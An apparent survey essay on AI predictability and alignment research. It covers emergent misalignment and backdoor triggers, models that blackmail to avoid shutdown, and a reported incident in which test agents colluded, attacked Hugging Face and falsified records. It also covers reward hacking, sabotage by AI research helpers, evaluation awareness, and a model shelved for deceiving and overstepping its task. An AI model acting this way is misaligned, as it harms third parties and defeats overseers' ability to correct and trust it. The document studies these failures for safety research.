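People who could not correct the AI would also depend on it continuing to spare them. If there were a 1% chance each year that it stopped, because its aims changed or it found a better use for the Earth, they would have about an even chance of surviving for 69 years. They could try to reduce that risk only if the AI let them.

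## How predictable AI systems have been so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast about a superintelligence, but people have made many forecasts about weaker AI systems. These can be about aggregate performance, typical behaviour or rare failures. For example, a company preparing a customer-service chatbot might want to know its average score on a set of test questions, how it will usually answer an angry customer, and whether one conversation in a million will end with deadly advice. Developers have been good at forecasting some kinds of aggregate performance, and much worse at the rest.

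### Forecasting performance

Before they train a large model, developers can forecast its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the usual pattern as a power law:

l(N) ∝ N^(−α)

Here l is the loss, N is the number of weights, and α is a constant that developers estimate from small models. If α were 0.1, ten times as many weights would lower the loss by about 21%, and a hundred times as many by about 37%. Similar laws relate the loss to the amount of training text and computing power. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

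The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so developers can't tell from it which tasks a model will be able to do. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and arithmetic is a common example. Some of this suddenness may come from how people measure success, because steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a sudden new ability when only completed tasks count. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one task in 1,000. At 80% per step it will complete 11% of them, at 95% it will complete 60%, and at 99% it will complete 90%.

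OpenAI predicted, from much smaller models, how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But developers can make such predictions only for abilities they have thought to measure. A company might learn from a forecast of its next model's loss, or error at predicting text, that the model will be better, but not that it will be the first one able to disempower humanity.

### Consistent and random errors

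Even if developers know how often a model will fail, they may not know how. If it consistently pursues the wrong goal, observers who work out the goal can foresee much of what it will do. If its errors are random, they can at best estimate how often it will make them. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which kind of error is more common. They divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how widely its results scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

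incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For example, suppose that three machines are each supposed to pour 100 ml of water.

| Machine | Amount poured | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 110 ml | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90 ml or 110 ml, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 105 ml or 115 ml, equally often | 100 | 25 | 0.2 |

Machines A and B are equally inaccurate overall, but only A makes the same mistake every time.

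In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all much weaker than the best models of October 2026. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, bugs to fix in real software, and questions meant to reveal dangerous attitudes. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

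In every setting, the errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among a model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more scattered errors, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the randomness, but an AI acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

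The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were equally random or slightly more random, but the trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

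Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a wrong goal. Their hypothetical example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. The measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would have an incoherence of almost 1, even though it makes almost no errors. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because its behavior doesn't vary.

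The word "incoherence" can be misleading in the software tests, because a model's incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals its success rate. Suppose a model passes a test 30% of the time, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Its bias is 0.7, which squares to 0.49, and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so its incoherence is 0.21 / (0.49 + 0.21), or 0.3. A better model that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.9.

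A commenter adds that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect rock-paper-scissors player would count as highly incoherent. Another objection in the critique is that a deceptive AI could look erratic and friendly while it was being measured. One of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

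Another commenter defends the paper's relevance. If an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its aims do, it should fail consistently, like the AI in CoinRun that kept running to the end of the level. Random failures would be evidence against that kind of misalignment. The commenter considers this evidence extremely weak, which seems fair.

Task difficulty may also explain the main finding, that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, since models reason for longer about harder questions and may guess more on them. Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question to rule this out, but a critic doubts that this works. For some questions, a short argument might make only one wrong answer look plausible, while longer arguments could make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then give more scattered answers because of the questions, even if long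 reasoning did not make models erratic. A company can still use the correlation to predict when errors will be scattered, but the correlation can't show that a more capable AI will be erratic too.

The idea behind the paper comes from a 2023 blog post by Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. He asked volunteers with a research background to rank 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations. Some volunteers ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent, but the volunteers disagreed widely about what was coherent. Sohl-Dickstein argued that incoherent AI is less likely to take people by surprise, because its faults will be obvious at every stage of development.

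He also allowed that a smarter system might be less coherent and still more effective. He suggested treating a system's effectiveness as its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. On that assumption, a system with an ability of 10 that uses 90% of it scores 9, while one with an ability of 1,000 that uses only 30% scores 300, so people could lose to an AI that was less coherent than they were.

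### Emergent misalignment

Developers can also change a model's typical behaviour without meaning to, as emergent misalignment shows. *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues, describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for computer code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected.

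The model also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues measured the effect by asking eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

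*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) added results for the newer GPT-4.1.

| Model | Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Code with undisclosed security flaws | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | 0% |
| GPT-4o | The same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | 0% |
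| GPT-4.1 | Code with undisclosed security flaws | About 50% |

The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on the intention the code suggests, because an assistant that secretly gives a customer unsafe code looks malicious, while one that helps a teacher does not. Other researchers got similar results from bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

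The effect was nearly absent in weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, so developers who tested only those models would probably have missed it. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could ask thousands of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong.

Unusually, there is some record of what researchers expected in this case. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, without telling them it was surprising. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the people they asked did not expect it, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. The supplement to the *Nature* paper also states that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*,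 a follow-up by other researchers, describes the survey as showing that the result was highly unexpected.

Researchers have since found a partial explanation. Some identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the network. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then becomes active in conversations about other things. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that, according to one of these studies, a broad change of character is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one. Similarly, an actor might find it easier to play a villain than an otherwise kind and honest person who sabotages code.

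In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside models as the models read the test questions, before the harmful training. From this they could partly predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the training. Researchers could therefore forecast some details of an effect that had surprised them a year earlier, but only once they knew to look for it.

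It is still uncertain how widespread and stable the effect is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models from all four families tested, including recent ones, became less aligned after training on insecure code. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate the effect in 12 models with publicly available weights. Only 2 of them became consistently misaligned, mostly at the largest sizes.

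*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly influenced the results. At first, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this turned out to depend largely on how long the answers in the examples were. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar percentages of misaligned answers can misbehave in quite different ways, and that these percentages also depend on the judge, the questions and the threshold. The 20% figure is therefore not a fixed property of GPT-4o. If a detail as small as answer length can change the outcome, the effect of a new training method will be even harder to predict.

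### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest example of a serious failure outside a planned experiment is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and outside researchers each published findings on 26 August. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

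OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Some of the exercises were impossible because people had set them up incorrectly. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of starting to communicate they had found a way to produce the answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. To foresee the attack, an observer would have had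 to know both the agents' goal and their mistaken belief about the scorer.

People had foreseen some of this in general terms. Researchers already knew that AIs exploit faults in their scoring, and instrumental convergence gives an agent with almost any goal a reason to gather information and allies. An observer who knew that the agents were trying hard to get a passing score might have expected them to look for another way when they couldn't get it honestly, without knowing what they would find. This is close to Vingean uncertainty, although an agent's next move can be hard to predict even if the agent isn't smarter than people.

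The details of the attack were harder to predict. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes five things she was wrong about. She expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or several that had come from a single agent. She thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a misunderstanding, and that the agents had wanted to steal answers. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own exercises to help the group, and that they tried hard to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the records it examined, all on a small scale. Cotra had these expectations even after OpenAI announced the incident, when she knew that an attack had happened but not what kind it was.

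The number of agents matters for predicting rare failures. Suppose that each of 30,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a secret message board. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A trial with 100 agents would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. These figures are invented, but METR found that other agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, so setting up a board was probably not a one-off event. Once the main board existed, other agents found it and joined in, so an action that might be very rare for a single agent led to behaviour shared by hundreds.

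The attack also does not look like the failure of a distracted AI. Hundreds of agents worked towards a common aim for days, and some assigned tasks to others. Hägele and colleagues had warned that an AI with a badly specified training objective might make mostly consistent errors. They believed their own tasks did not have this fault, so their results are weak evidence about agents that pursue a score in ways nobody intended.

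METR's investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They missed some of the communication and did not investigate what happened after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

People who agree about what happened still disagree about how alarming it is. Cotra compares the incident with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files. By that standard, she writes, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. One of her readers describes it more simply, as a system that tried very hard to complete its task and found communicating and hiding information useful. Both descriptions can be true, since an AI could also try to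 take over an AI company because that would help it complete its task. But Cotra's estimate depends on how quickly agents become more ambitious and better at hiding, which we can't learn from a single incident.

### Systems smarter than their observers

None of these systems was smarter overall than the people observing it, so the cases do not directly test the claim that people cannot predict a superintelligence. GPT-4o and the game-playing agent that found odd ways to score points both surprised people without outwitting them. In GPT-4o's case, researchers had not understood how training it on one task would affect its behaviour on others.

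This is partly encouraging, because people can sometimes remove the causes of such surprises. Anyone could have discovered emergent misalignment earlier by running the right experiment, and OpenAI could have checked for impossible exercises and isolated its agents better. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

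People also had advantages in these cases that they might not have with a smarter system. Researchers could train misaligned copies of GPT-4o as often as they liked, and the copies could not stop them. METR's investigators could read the agents' messages and written reasoning, in which the agents often discussed cheating openly. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. A superintelligence that wanted to mislead its observers might leave much less evidence, and one that could recognize tests might behave differently during them.

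The trends are also inconclusive. Emergent misalignment has been stronger in more capable models, which suggests that experiments on weak models can underestimate a problem, but this is only one effect. Random errors show different trends on easy and hard questions. Scaling laws are the most reliable trend, but they describe how well a model predicts text, and a model could get steadily better at that whatever its goals.

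The record fits the weak reading of the second premise better than the strong one. People have foreseen some general tendencies of AI systems, such as cheating for a higher score, but not the particular actions that followed. The usefulness of such a forecast depends on how general it is. A company that expects its agents to cheat somehow will know to distrust their scores, but it may not think to warn another company that the agents are about to attack it.

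## Whether what works on weaker AI will work on stronger AI

In the example of a design with 20 fatal faults, the chance of success depended on how well the lessons from early faults applied to later ones. Alignment researchers disagree about how far such lessons will apply to AI, even when they work at the same company and see the same results. Three of them set out their views between November 2025 and March 2026. All three agree that training can make current models behave fairly well and that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, but they draw different conclusions from this.

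### The case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, became nervous enough about the growth of reinforcement learning during 2025 to write an internal memo. Models with a lot of this training were cheating on software tests and lying, and most of them would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, he thought the memo had proved too pessimistic and that alignment increasingly looked solvable.

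His main evidence comes from automated audits. A developer gives an auditing AI a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to get the target model to misbehave, and another AI judges the conversation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time. Anthropic also added some training examples aimed at reducing blackmail and similar behaviours, and these behaviours fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

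Leike calls the audits very imperfect. Anthropic also uses them to guide its fixes, so its models may improve faster on the audits than elsewhere. But other tests and users' impressions also suggest that the models have improved, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

Leike concludes that simple training methods are very effective at steering a model, and that it would be easy to use them to make an evil version of Claude. Easy steering therefore helps only while developers can tell whether a model is becoming more or less aligned. At present they can, because they understand what models write and do. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode". Once models do things that nobody understands, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test that developers can't see and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise hard tasks that have no clear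 right answer, and made little progress.

### Better behaviour and higher stakes

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. But he thinks alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. Models are still dishonest at times, cheat for higher scores and give in to determined attackers.

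Suppose each generation of AI makes serious mistakes half as often per task, but people give it three times as many tasks. The number of serious mistakes then grows by half each generation and is about 7.6 times as high after five. The harm grows even faster if people also trust the AI with more important tasks. These figures are invented. Barak's graphs, which are also "fake", show his intuitions, so they explain his view but are not evidence for it.

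Barak thinks perhaps the best news is that models have shown little scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He thinks alignment has kept improving in this way even though AI has arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. But Leike says people can still understand what models do. Both could be right if Barak means the amount of work and Leike means its difficulty, since a person can still follow any one page of what a million agents write even though nobody can read it all. If so, developers have coped with more work than people can read, but they have not yet coped with work that is too hard for people to understand.

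Barak's good news may not last. A few months after he wrote, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. He had warned that if models began scheming, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment, because models already understand their own situation quite well.

### The parts that developers have hardly met

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that this reassures him little. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo moon landings, and he sees little evidence against that so far.

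One hard part is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. If an AI designs payment systems that are too complicated for engineers to follow, a design that only looks secure will earn the same reward as one that is. Hubinger thinks this has not happened yet. People already use AI to help them read transcripts, but only because there is so much to read.

The other hard part is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Early in 2024, Hubinger listed three ways training might produce bad goals and estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic.

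| Source of bad goals | Chance of catastrophe (2024 estimate) | His assessment in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Lower, at 1–5%, because larger models still only predict text |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character | 10–15% | Developers have met it, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers have hardly met it, because they have done little such training |

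The bad characters that models play have been easy to detect because they are often crude. A model that blackmails an engineer behaves much like an evil computer in a film. Hubinger argues that reinforcement learning selects characters that succeed at their tasks, and that a more capable model can play more capable characters. It might therefore stop imitating fictional AIs and start acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would, which could include hiding its intentions well. He admits that this argument is a bit weird. Nobody has written about a real superintelligence from experience, so the model's prediction might be poor.

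He worries most about long tasks. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies can make money from AIs that pursue aims over long periods, such as an AI chief executive, so they will train AIs to do this.
2. Such tasks reward gaining resources and influence, and enough training on them produces an agent with steady long-term goals.
3. Most agents of this kind have a reason to behave well during training, so that developers leave their goals alone.
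4. Once an agent does this, rewarding its results no longer pushes its goals in any direction, so they can be arbitrarily bad.

Hubinger mentions Vending-Bench as an example of where this could start. In this test, a model runs a business for a long time and tries to make money. Training a model on such tasks would directly reward it for seeking power.

The third step relies on instrumental convergence, so the objections to that idea apply here too. One is that an agent that began with a decent character might want its developers to correct it. The fourth step assumes that developers look only at results, but they can also look for bad goals inside the network. Hubinger has some hope that they will succeed, because he argues that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test but won't clearly be better at not thinking about the test while acting.

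If Hubinger is right, the danger depends on the kind of training as well as on how capable the model is. A much smarter model trained only on short tasks might be safer than a slightly smarter one that had spent months learning to run companies. Leike's measurements come from models with little training on long tasks like this, so they are weak evidence about the effects of such training.

Researchers can investigate this in advance with "model organisms", models they deliberately misalign to study the fault. Hubinger next wants to build them for long tasks. He would have much less reason to worry if models trained to run businesses for long periods still accepted correction when it cost them money. If they learned to behave well only until training ended, Leike would have less reason to trust simple fixes.

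### Handing the research to AI

Leike thinks people can leave the hard parts to an AI if they build one that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust to do it. They could still read and understand its work, because alignment research is their own field. He reasons that if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI of human ability can too. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts.

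Anthropic had an early success in April 2026 with *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People would face a similar problem in training a superintelligence. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small model with a few billion weights. Each agent would study earlier research, describe a method, train the small model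 for about 30 minutes and receive a score. It could then learn from the other agents' results before trying again.

The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 on an honesty test had closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages. Using the geometric mean discourages methods that work on only some of the tests. Closing 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

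According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is direct evidence that a fix found on one model can work on a stronger one. But people could still understand everything the larger models did, so the study did not test the change Leike and Hubinger worry about.

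The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average. The difference between the best methods was much smaller. Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

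Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure was also the highest of about 150 scores. If 150 methods were all equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with the researchers' $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

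Another experiment came closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on automated audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive, but the score may be inflated because Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose the examples. The two models were also only two points apart on an index of general ability, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself.

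A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the study reports came from cheating. However, the monitor found many of these cases because the agents discussed the cheating in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

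Chen and colleagues had a way to measure each fault before they began. An agent cannot work this way on a fault that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to appear in tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much slower. If one experiment took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better.

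### Whether the helpers can be trusted

Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because it is safer to let AI work on them. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks people are bad at judging, because people will not notice its errors. The main objection to handing the research over to AI is that people would have to trust it most on the work that is hardest for them to check.

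A misaligned AI helper could leave taking over the world to a successor that it had helped design to share its aims. The sabotage might be as simple as altering a few results so that a useless safety method appeared to work. People would then deploy the next model believing that the method had made it safe.

Honest helpers could also mislead people. One of Leike's readers points out that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do all the research, they may all make the same mistake and approve it. The reader adds that research involves small judgements throughout, such as which results to plot, so people cannot pick out the doubtful parts and check only those. Chen and colleagues' study was also vulnerable to shared mistakes, because the same model was both researcher and monitor.

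Leike suggests some partial remedies, such as having agents try many ideas and then repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Repeating an experiment will catch a lucky result, but not a design mistake that is present every time.

Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people still need to work on the hard parts themselves. They might have to solve some of those parts just to align the helper. People who had never worked on them would also struggle to direct the helper or judge its results. He also wants developers to make sabotage as difficult as possible, so that they can get useful research even from a misaligned model. This approach is called AI control, and he expects it to work only on models below some level of ability.

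Barak argues that today's AIs are not aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expects progress to need many rounds of experiments, and doesn't think the field is missing one clever idea that an AI could supply. In the meantime, he expects companies to keep using AI for increasingly important work.

A more capable model would probably be a better research assistant and a better saboteur. Researchers could test which effect matters more by having one AI plant flaws in research code and asking people, helped by other AIs, to find them. A benchmark of this kind already exists. If reviewers kept finding most of the flaws as the saboteurs improved, Leike's plan would look much safer. If they found fewer with each generation of models, people would have to give up the plan or use it only for results they could check in some other way.

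### Tests that a model can recognise

All these measurements lose value if models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI says such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests on its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, studied one experimental training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

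Newer figures are higher, although researchers measured them differently. During audits, Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that a model is treating the situation as a test and letting this affect an important choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, which leaves readers unable to tell how far to adjust the audit results.

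Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models would respect warnings, and compared the results with how the same models behaved in similar real programming work. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 23% of the real ones. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

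Success seems to have depended most on what a model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

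A more capable model would probably guess a test's purpose correctly more often. Suppose a model always makes one of these two guesses and its success rate with each stays the same. It would score about 42% if it guessed correctly half the time and about 57% if it guessed correctly 90% of the time, even though it was no more willing to respect warnings. Some of the improvement between generations could therefore come from better guessing.

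Another result points in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a few days and used one task and one added line, and its author describes it as tentative. But if the pattern is real, a developer who used obvious tests would greatly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

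This makes it harder to extend Leike's trend to later models. In 2025 his team tried to estimate the effect of evaluation awareness by looking inside the models. They also removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the model became less aware of being tested and better behaved. That is good evidence that the improvement was real for Opus 4.5, but weaker evidence for models that recognise tests more often. Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

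Developers can make tests more realistic, but the next generation of models may recognize a test that the current one mistakes for real use. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, models can spot even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. OpenAI therefore also watches how its models behave in training and in real use, and has AI auditors search for failures. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and made up records. Developers also rely heavily on models' written reasoning, which is becoming harder to monitor.

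Monitoring AI in real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it only shows how AI behaves in situations that have already occurred. No AI has yet had a good chance to escape human control permanently.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model deceived people more than its predecessor had and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first.

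The model had also become better at difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, stopping before a job is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance getting an agent to push through obstacles with keeping it within its limits. An agent that keeps looking for ways round an obstacle will sometimes find one it isn't permitted to use.

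This partly supports Leike's side, since the tests revealed a problem and OpenAI acted on it before release. But it is also an exception to the trend that Leike and Barak describe, because a more capable model was worse aligned than the one before, and OpenAI did not know why. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company plans to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. The new training could solve the problem by teaching the model to stay within its limits, but if the model learns only to report its actions more convincingly, the next round of test results may look just as good.

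A failed test also tells developers more than a passed one. Suppose that a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If misaligned models have become so good at recognising tests that the test catches only 20% of them, passing it lowers the chance that a model is misaligned only to about 26%. A model that fails is misaligned however few the test catches. So the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was sensible even if OpenAI's tests were poor, but a much more capable successor that passed the same tests might not be safe to release.

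### Results that could change minds

Outsiders are beginning to check how good the tests are. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its work from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, plans to spend six weeks investigating how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The improvements that developers report will be more believable if the tests predict real behaviour well. Otherwise, Leike and Barak will have less reason to think that models have been getting better aligned.

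Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened in internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Barak's optimism depends heavily on claims like these because he relies on models to monitor one another. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

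Good results on all four claims would not settle Hubinger's main worry, because they would come from models whose work people can still follow. He wants researchers to get better at predicting how a model will behave where they cannot check, based on how they train it. Chen and colleagues suggest practising by using what was known about each generation of models to forecast the faults of the next, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment. If such forecasts began to come true, even when one model was far more capable than the last, pessimists would have a good reason to trust methods developed on weaker AI. Optimists would have to explain why the jump to superintelligence should be different if new kinds of fault kept surprising forecasters.

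## How much time alignment research has

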